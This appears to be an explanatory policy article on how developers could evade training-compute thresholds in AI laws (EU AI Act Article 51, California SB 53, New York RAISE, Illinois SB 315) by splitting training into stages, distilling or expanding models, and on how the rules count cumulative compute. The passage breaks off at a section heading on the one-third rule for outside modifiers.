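# How compute and capability limits on AI are evaded by splitting work, and how they can be made to add up

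## What compute and capability caps count, and what splitting does to them

Several governments decide which artificial intelligence models to regulate by how much computing was used to train them. A typical law sets a threshold, measured in arithmetic operations. Developers whose models took more than that to train must publish safety plans, test the models or report accidents, while developers below the threshold have no such duties. Some proposals would ban training above a given threshold. Other limits concern what a model can do or how much harm it could cause, but they too apply to a single model, company or incident.

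A developer can sometimes get around a limit by dividing a large piece of work into parts that each stay below it, even though the parts together exceed it. How well this works depends on how training uses computing power and on exactly what each rule measures.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. To train the model, the developer repeatedly feeds it text cut into short fragments called tokens, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. This arithmetic is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic step. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

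Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this total from the speed of the hardware, which engineers quote in operations per second. The Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, has a nominal speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (190 billion billion) in a week. A law article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's rate the car's speed.

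There are two ways to arrive at the total, which the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* calls hardware-based and parameter-based. The hardware-based method starts from the chips, their speed and their running time. The parameter-based method needs only the size of the model and of its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

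The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The model uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) quotes the same figure for the model. A single A100 running at full nominal speed would need 200,000 weeks to do this work.

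There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and the formula gets harder to apply as model designs grow more complicated. Heim and Koessler think the details hardly matter, because the compute used to train the largest models has been growing about fourfold every year, so a 20 per cent error amounts to about seven weeks of growth. This is reasonable for a developer far above or far below a limit. The argument is weaker for a developer that deliberately aims just below the limit, because the choice of method could determine whether it counts as over.

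### Pre-training, fine-tuning and inference

Developers build a model in stages. They first pre-train it on a large and varied body of data, which gives it its general abilities, and then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Many also add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. These 2024 figures probably understate current practice, because developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

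A small amount of later training can greatly improve a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If these estimates are right, a model with 10^25 FLOP of pre-training could perform like an unenhanced one with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. They still recommend that regulators count only pre-training. They argue that the known scaling laws describe only pre-training, and that downstream companies fine-tune the same model so many times that repeated measurement would be impractical. Legislators have mostly included at least some later training in the total.

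Inference is running a finished model to produce output. A single request takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but a popular system answers requests from hundreds of millions of people, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that inference can in time exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. The thresholds in the main laws leave out nearly all inference compute because they count only what goes into making a model.

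### Why regulators count compute at all

Compute matters to a regulator only as a proxy for what a model can do. Researchers have observed that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises along with parameters and data, a pattern they call scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and performance then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, in which an almost correct sum counts as wrong. This dispute changes little for a regulator, because many dangerous tasks also require a correct result.

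Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without learning trade secrets. Because training cost rises with compute, a high limit does not affect universities and small firms.

A fixed compute limit weakens over time because the same ability takes less compute to reach. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate held for three years, 10^25 FLOP would achieve what took 1.6 × 10^26 at the start. A part small enough to stay under today's limit might therefore match a whole model that was once well over it. For such reasons, Heim and Koessler want to use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and then to base precautions on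 tests of the model itself.

They also list resistance to circumvention among the merits of compute, because a developer that uses less of it to escape a rule generally ends up with a weaker and therefore less dangerous model. This argument is convincing when the developer actually uses less compute, but a developer that splits the work still uses the full amount and lowers only the figure measured under the rule.

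### Thresholds, caps and counting units

A threshold is an amount above which legal duties begin, and a cap is an amount a developer may not exceed. Both need a counting unit, which is the thing whose compute or activity the rule measures. The unit can be a training run, a model, a cluster of chips, a running copy of a model, a customer account or a company. Splitting work evades thresholds and caps by keeping each unit small while the total grows.

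Suppose a developer carries out twelve training runs of 10^24 FLOP each, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25, and the limit is 10^25. If each run continues training the same model from where the last stopped, the model exceeds a per-model limit, but no run exceeds a per-run limit. If the runs produce twelve unrelated models, the total matters only under a limit on the whole company. Whether the runs should be added together therefore depends on what they have in common.

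A rule can count things other than compute. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a paper on the law firm Cravath's website, lists benchmark scores, revenue, numbers of users, kinds of use and numbers of parameters. New York's original frontier AI law covered developers that spent more than $5 million on the compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law instead counts a company's annual revenue together with that of its affiliates, which are companies under common control.

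Limits on capability and harm also have counting units. Under the European Union's AI Act, the test is whether a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", so an evaluator tests a single model. California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Two incidents that each cause $600 million of damage fall outside that definition, though they total $1.2 billion.

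The table sets out the main compute limits as they stand in late 2026.

| Instrument | Number | Counting unit | Effect above the number | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | One general-purpose model, by cumulative training compute | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, and with it duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks, secure the model and report incidents | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
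| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | One foundation model, including the developer's later modifications | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework for large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | Law since 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
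| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Law since 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | One model; a separate rule covered computing clusters, by speed | Reports to the federal government | Issued October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
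| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP for pre-training; 10^23 for fine-tuning | A model's pre-training and its fine-tuning, each with its own limit; a separate rule covers clusters of chips | Prohibition | Proposal without legal force |

The European number comes from the European Commission's text of *Article 51*. The three state definitions have nearly identical wording in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the start date of the California law, and the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the shared start date in New York and Illinois. BillSponsor's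 *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) record the signatures. The treaty figures come from Rahman's summary of the proposal.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent (European Commission, 2025). A developer that splits its work to stay under 10^25 FLOP could therefore still have its model designated. According to BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*, the Commission's non-binding guidelines use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate certain kinds of output, as the sign that a model is general-purpose.

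The American compute thresholds could change soon. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, but that about 30 are projected to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A newer federal executive order creates a voluntary regime and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose the compute figure.

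### Duties and prohibitions give different reasons to split

Most enacted thresholds impose duties on developers who cross them but leave the training lawful. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a safety framework, but none of these duties limits the size of a training run.

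New York comes closest to a prohibition. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so a company can lift the bar by filing a form and paying a fee.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is a cap in the strict sense because it would ban pre-training above 10^24 FLOP, which is one tenth of the European threshold and about one thirty-eighth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would remain legal but be monitored. The treaty would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, to make it hard to spread a forbidden run over many small sets of hardware.

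A developer that splits its work to stay under a threshold avoids some paperwork, perhaps an audit, and outside attention. In New York, the civil penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at around $100 million. Those savings are modest, but splitting to evade a cap gives the developer a model it could not lawfully have at all. A determined developer might therefore accept delays, extra costs and a loss of quality that nobody would accept to avoid a transparency report. This means that the technical ease of splitting is not enough to predict how often developers will do it.

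### Compute structuring and the four ways to divide work

Seferis and Fist define compute structuring as developers splitting or modifying their computing work to avoid regulation. The name comes from banking, where "transaction structuring" means breaking a large transaction into smaller ones that each stay under the amount a bank must report. The definition includes modification because a developer might also disguise training as another kind of computing without splitting it.

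Evasion is defined partly by purpose, which is hard to observe. Developers often divide work for ordinary reasons. They save a half-trained model and resume training later, and they may link distant data centres because no single site can draw enough electricity; Rahman cites an analysis by Sevilla and Troynikov that found such links technically feasible. Divided work is therefore not proof of evasion. A rule that adds the parts together regardless of motive avoids this problem, but it also catches people who did not intend to evade anything.

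Splitting can defeat a rule in two ways. Sometimes the rule counts each run separately, so a series of short runs keeps the legal total small. In other cases the legal total is over the limit, but the regulator doesn't find out. Article 51 of the EU Act, for instance, counts the cumulative computation used to train a model, wherever the chips are. Spreading the run over ten sites does not lower that total, though it may make the run much harder to notice. Better drafting can fix the first problem, but the second requires detection.

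There are four main ways to divide the work, and each keeps a different counting unit small.

**Successive stages** divide the work over time. The developer trains a model for a while, saves it, and continues from the saved copy in a new job. Each job can stay under a per-run limit, even though the final model contains the results of all of them.

**Separate sites** can share a training run. Groups of chips in different places each train a copy of the model, or hold part of it, and exchange updates over a network. No site needs to be large enough to attract attention or require registration, so this method can evade rules that assess each cluster separately.

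**Separate owners or accounts** divide the computing on paper. Several companies, or several customer accounts at one or more cloud providers, each pay for a share. The chips and the training method may be the same as they would be for a single owner, but the total recorded under each name is smaller. This matters for any rule that counts computing by customer or company.

**Many calls or agents** divide the use of existing models. A user breaks a task into small requests, or gives it to many copies of an AI agent, a system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The user trains no new model, so a training threshold does not count this work, and a test of a single copy may miss what many copies can do together. Assembling such a system also does not make a company a regulated developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier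 AI Developers* (2026) points out that firms that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act.

Seferis and Fist give a somewhat different list: sequential workloads, disaggregated workloads that run in parallel and share updates, and masking. They leave out calls and agents because their subject is training on rented cloud hardware, and they treat the use of several accounts or providers as a feature of the other schemes. In practice the divisions combine. For example, a developer could run each successive stage under a different account, which would keep both the count per run and the count per customer low.

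## Training a model in successive stages below a limit

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute limit is hard to circumvent because using less compute weakens the model. This holds if the model design and training method are fixed. By contrast, they say, a developer might be able to lower a benchmark score without making the model much less capable. Better methods reach the same ability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler treat this as the field's natural progress, not as circumvention.

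That progress can be large. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the AI company Cohere, lists small models that outperform much bigger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Such gains weaken any fixed limit for all developers, including those not trying to avoid it.

A developer that trains a model in stages can stay below a limit without giving up any compute if the rule counts each job separately. The developer can also start from an existing model. The new model then inherits abilities from the old one, but the new model's compute total may not include the compute used to create them.

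*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several techniques that can evade compute limits, three of which concern training: fine-tuning a model already below the limit, reusing one model to train another, and expanding a small trained model into a larger one.

### Fine-tuning a model that is already below the limit

Suppose a developer has trained a model using less compute than the limit and wants a better one, but training a larger model from scratch would cross the limit. The developer can instead continue training the existing model on general-purpose data, again using less compute than the limit. The model stays the same size but receives more training. This saves no compute, so it helps the developer only if the rule ignores the second stage or counts it separately.

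Most fine-tuning is far too small to matter here. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to find the point at which it stops being an adjustment and becomes retraining under another name. They looked for the smallest amount of extra compute that would produce a measurable gain, and used the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022. Under that law, as they apply it, a model's prediction error on new text falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The measured error has a standard deviation of about 1 per cent, so it must fall by about 2 per cent before anyone can be 95 per cent confident that the model has improved. The compute must therefore grow by a factor of

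0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

which is an increase of 14.4 per cent. They round this up to 15 per cent, and it makes no difference whether the developer adds it in one go or in instalments. For a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 14.4 per cent is about 1.3 × 10^24 more, which brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25. A larger second stage achieves more. By the same formula, doubling the original compute cuts the error by about 10 per cent.

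The 14.4 per cent figure is less exact than it looks. Pistillo and Villalobos took it from a law about pre-training and assumed that fine-tuning on general data behaves the same way. They didn't test this by fine-tuning models by different amounts and comparing the results. The law also describes average error over general text, and a small, well-chosen stage can improve a particular skill much more. In three families of models they plot, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, fine-tuning took less than 10 per cent of training compute and still had a significant effect on test scores. They also cite UL2R, a technique that can drastically improve performance on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill therefore can't assume that a stage below 15 per cent is harmless.

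A developer that keeps adding stages to a model of fixed size also gets less improvement per operation than a larger model would give. A small model learns less and less from each additional token, which is why developers commonly increase training data in proportion to parameters. The loss may be tolerable, since Pistillo and Villalobos note that most developers already depart from the ideal ratio of data to parameters for engineering or economic reasons.

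### Reusing one model to train another

In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a new model, called the student, on the outputs of an existing model, called the teacher. For example, the teacher answers many questions, and the student learns to produce similar answers. The student is usually much smaller and cheaper to run, and it gains much of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training.

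Reinforcement learning has two related methods. In kickstarting, trained agents give demonstrations to a student learning the same task from scratch, and the student may end up better than its teachers. Reincarnation techniques use previously trained agents to train a new one quickly.

Pistillo and Villalobos assume that reuse can save up to about tenfold in compute. The studies behind this number measured quite different things:

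- Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
- MiniMA, a student of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, took 50 times less compute.
- TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher BERT, and DistilBERT is 40 per cent smaller. These are savings in size, which need not equal savings in training compute.
- In a comparison of distilled and ordinary models, the best distilled ones reached the same performance with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.
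- A kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps.
- Reincarnated agents needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it.

Tenfold is thus a round number from the middle of a wide range. If the teacher is below the limit, the student has to surpass it to help with evasion, because a student that only matches it gives the developer nothing new except lower running costs. The only result in the list that measures the gain from surpassing a teacher in compute is a saving of 2 to 5 times. If the teacher is above the limit, the student only has to match it, but then somebody has already trained a model above the limit.

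Adding the teacher's compute to the student's removes the saving from distillation. If the student needs a tenth of the teacher's compute, the total is 1.1 times the teacher's compute alone. Distillation saves compute only when one teacher serves many students, or when someone other than the student's developer trained the teacher.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and sells only a student model below the threshold. This could work against a rule that applies only to released models. It fails against a cap on training if inspectors find the teacher, because training it was already a breach. The teacher can also belong to another company. The student's developer then needs only access to the teacher's outputs, through one account or many. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025),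 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, asks whether a small model's training compute should include that of a larger model that wrote its training data, but leaves the question open.

### Expanding a small trained model

In expansion, the developer copies the parameters of a small trained model into part of a larger network, fills the rest with new parameters, and trains the result. The new parameters can be derived from the old ones or set independently. Because part of the network already works, the larger model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch.

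Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving between 20 and 76 per cent. The top figure comes from a method called Mango, which saved 76.4 per cent on the image classifier DeiT-B. The highest saving they list for a language model is 59.9 per cent, which Mango achieved on GPT-Base. On BERT-Base, Mango saved 39.2 per cent. A method called LiGO, which starts from models half the final size, saved 44.7 per cent on BERT-Base and 22.5 per cent on GPT2-Medium. BERT-Base has only about 110 million parameters, and it is uncertain whether results at that scale carry over to models thousands of times larger.

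Expansion can defeat a limit in two ways. First, if a rule counts the small model's training and the later growth separately, each part can stay below the limit while the sum exceeds it. Adding the parts together solves this. Second, expansion reduces the total compute needed, so even the sum can fall below the limit. If a model would need 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch and expansion halves that, the developer needs about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold even with every operation counted. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, grown models saved about half the compute, and training the small starting model took only 1 per cent of the total.

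Under Heim and Koessler's distinction, this second effect is closer to natural progress than to circumvention, because the developer has found a way to train with less compute and has not understated its total. Either way, the regulator faces a model that falls below the limit but has the abilities of one above it.

If a developer uses exactly 10^25 FLOP and saves 20 per cent, its model would match one that took 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch. With a 76 per cent saving, it would match one that took 4.2 × 10^25, and with a tenfold saving from reuse, one that took 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that such estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure savings. A researcher testing a new growth method wants to show that it beats ordinary training, not to find out how much a frontier developer would save. The figures give a rough idea of scale, but they are too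 imprecise for a law to use any of them as an exact discount.

### Reinforcement learning has made the later stages bigger

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, noting that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much at the time. Epoch AI similarly reports that, until recently, developers put about 100 times as much compute into pre-training most language models as into everything afterwards.

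This changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, and found that they could use far more compute in this stage and still get worthwhile improvements. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, OpenAI used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. That figure almost certainly refers to the reasoning stage. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI likewise reported using ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

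Few developers publish enough to compare the later stages with pre-training. The available figures vary enormously.

| Model | Later training counted | Size relative to pre-training | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Reinforcement learning | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Reinforcement learning | Under 1% | Chip-hours that Nvidia reported |
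| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 3.75% | Reported chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | About 20% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | Reinforcement learning | Roughly 9–21% by cost, 3–12% by FLOP | Calculated from Xiaomi's figures |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | Continued pre-training and reinforcement learning | About 570% | Cursor's statement that this was 85% of all compute |

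Such numbers are uncertain, as a comparison of the two DeepSeek figures makes clear. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 were trained from the same base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives 100,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, which it equates to 3.75 per cent of pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimated about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1, assuming that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during training. The two models were not trained identically, but that alone may not explain a fivefold difference. The lower figure, for R1-Zero, has the firmer basis because it starts from reported chip time.

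A training stage can look small in FLOP and still be a considerable expense. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, gives unusually detailed figures. The Pro model uses 42 billion of its parameters for any one token and was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million. Epoch AI's formula for converting operations into dollars assumes that developers achieve 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's nominal speed in pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning. By that formula, pre-training would have cost $12 million to $28 million on a common type of Nvidia chip at $2 an hour. Reinforcement learning therefore added 9 to 21 per cent in money but only about 3 to 12 per cent in operations. These ranges leave out an intermediate stage of training on examples of agents at work, and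 Xiaomi may have paid a different price for computing.

For that money, the Pro model's score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Adjusting the model's parameters accounted for only 43.5 per cent of the cost, while generating attempts at the tasks accounted for 43.8 per cent and grading them for 12.7 per cent. A rule that counts only the operations used in parameter updates would therefore miss more than half of what the stage cost.

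Cursor, a software company, built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released openly. *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85 per cent of the model's compute to Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning, and the remaining 15 per cent to the base. Kimi K2.5 was itself trained in stages. Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then, according to Kimi, continued with about 15 trillion more. With 32 billion active parameters, those two stages took about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If that is the 15 per cent, Composer 2.5 took about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, of which Cursor supplied about 3.3 × 10^25. The estimate is rough, partly because Cursor's percentage may refer to cost and not to operations, but it suggests that Kimi K2.5 was below the European threshold and Composer 2.5 is well above it.

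This reverses the pattern that Heim and Koessler had in mind, a large pre-training run followed by small adjustments. A developer that had to pay for every stage would also put more of its budget into pre-training. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of training to find the best division of a fixed budget, and pre-training gets the largest share. Cursor didn't have to pay for the pre-training of Kimi K2.5, so it could put its whole budget into later stages. Any company that can afford those later stages can do the same with an open model.

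But later stages can replace pre-training only up to a point. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes the share of tasks a model solves as rising with compute, then levelling off at a ceiling that differs between training methods. A developer that has reached the ceiling gains little from more of the same training. Epoch AI adds that suitable problems are in limited supply, and that it is uncertain how well reasoning training carries over to work outside mathematics and coding.

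### Whether the older estimates are now too low

Later training no longer reliably takes about 1 per cent of pre-training compute. Some recent models still fit that figure, but others use many times more. A regulator that counted only pre-training would record about 15 per cent of the compute used to train Composer 2.5.

The 14.4 per cent figure was meant as the smallest stage that produces a measurable gain, but recent results suggest that much smaller stages can produce large gains on particular tasks. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training lets a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and keep the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training. In the second model, the later stage is 10 per cent of the earlier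 one, and the total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. The gain also comes from a better training method, not from dividing the work. Even so, a later stage below the 15 per cent line can now improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training, at least in mathematics, science and coding.

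Part of that gain appears only when the model runs. *How well does RL scale*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates that the first reasoning models took about 1.01 times as much compute to train as their base models. In the example Ord plots, the model also wrote chains of reasoning about 30 times as long, which improved its performance much more than the training did directly. The developer has then moved some of the compute from training to inference, where training thresholds don't count it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data on reinforcement learning are limited, that its efficiency has probably improved since o1 and o3, and that it also lets a model do some tasks it couldn't have done with any amount of extra inference. If that is right, the training stage contributes more to the improvement than Ord's example suggests.

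Recent cases of distillation suggest that it saves a lot of compute, but they don't measure how much. Before reinforcement learning, Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on data generated by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models then needed very little reinforcement learning, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra's scores were comparable to those of DeepSeek-R1 and o1. Epoch AI concludes that good benchmark results are weak evidence of how much compute a model's reasoning training took. Nvidia's model also had a strong starting point because it was derived from Llama 3.1-405B, which was pre-trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher model, the base model and the new training all contributed, and nobody has published a comparison that separates their effects. The tenfold assumption for reuse could therefore be too low for some skills and too high for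 general ability.

An outside observer who wants to add a teacher model's compute to its student's may first have to infer that there was a teacher. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* suggests that the non-reasoning version of Grok-3 did so well on a mathematics competition because xAI had trained it on outputs from reasoning models.

The estimates for expansion do not change, because a larger share for reinforcement learning does not directly affect how much a developer saves by growing a small model.

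### Ordinary reasons for training in stages

Nearly every current language model is trained in stages. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6-Pro first on text, then on text, images and sound together, then on examples of agents at work, and then with reinforcement learning. Each stage served a technical purpose. At the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Most of the people who made them had budgets too small to approach a regulatory limit.

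Developers reuse models because it saves money and time. A team of six developed Orca, and could hardly have trained a model of ChatGPT's size from scratch. Xiaomi took a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, trained it on the outputs of MiMo-V2.6, and released the result so that other researchers could study reinforcement learning cheaply. A fall in training compute between generations can also have a commercial explanation. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and attributes this to competition, because OpenAI could improve a smaller model quickly with the new methods, while applying them at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and experiments.

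Cursor does not appear to be trying to stay below a compute limit. It named the base model when it released Composer 2.5 and advertised how much compute it had added. It is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor was less open about the earlier Composer 2, which it announced in March 2026 without mentioning that it had built on Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports that the connection came out only after Kimi employees examined the model, and that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

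The public record gives no sign that Cursor was avoiding a compute limit. But whatever its reasons, anyone who relied on the Composer 2 announcement to add up the compute would have left out all of Moonshot's contribution until the Kimi employees spoke up.

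## Rules that add up compute over a model's history

To add up the compute used across a model's training stages, a regulator has to decide which operations count and which company is responsible for the total. The European Commission has set out in some detail what to count, but European and American rules are much less clear about who is responsible once a model passes from one company to another.

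### What the European total includes

Article 51 of the EU AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the "cumulative" computation used to train a model, so a developer can't stay under it by stopping and restarting training. The Act's preamble gives examples of what counts towards the total, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by a model). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a general rule that the provider should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name.

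If a provider trains on synthetic data that is not public, it should count the compute used to generate the data, including any data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. The same reasoning seems to cover reinforcement learning, where a model generates many attempts at each task. Counting those attempts can add a lot to the total, since Xiaomi used about as much compute generating attempts for MiMo-V2.6-Pro as it did adjusting the model's parameters.

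The compute used to produce existing parameters also counts when the provider builds them into a new model, whether by merging several models, averaging their parameters or starting a new network from an old one. In model expansion, the total therefore includes the compute used to train the small model and to expand it later.

The Commission's guidelines treat distillation differently, in that a provider need not count the compute used to train the teacher model. Before the guidelines came out, Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether the Act counted reuse when the teacher was itself below the threshold. Suppose a teacher the size of Llama 3.1-405B generates 1 trillion tokens of private training text. At about two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's developer counts that amount but can leave out the 3.8 × 10^25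 FLOP used to train the teacher, which is about 47 times as much.

If the developer publishes the text, even the 8.1 × 10^23 does not count. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. It also excludes model evaluations, failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning.

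The provider may use any estimation method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. This margin is wide for a model near the threshold, because a provider could estimate 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was just over 10^25. But the provider must document its assumptions, so an inspector can check them.

### Why later work by the same provider belongs to one model

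Developers distil, compress and merge models so often that the Commission found it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, so it defined a model's lifecycle broadly. The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run that builds the model's general abilities. It includes all later development by the provider or by contractors on its behalf, even after the model's release. It does not include smaller experimental runs before the large one.

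Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the final guidelines with the draft, notes that the final version explicitly states that a provider's own fine-tuning never produces a new model and that the compute test for a new model applies only to outsiders. Otherwise, a provider could argue that each large stage restarted the compute count.

The provider has to estimate the cumulative total before it starts the large run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If not, it should keep monitoring the total throughout the model's lifecycle and notify the Commission when it becomes clear that the model will cross the threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

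The broad definition of a model's lifecycle is somewhat at odds with the exclusion for teachers. If a developer keeps a large teacher off the market and sells only the student, the exclusion gives the developer a lower compute count. But the Commission names distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models, so it could perhaps argue that the student is a further stage in the teacher's lifecycle. The guidelines do not specify which view prevails.

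### The one-third rule for outside modifiers

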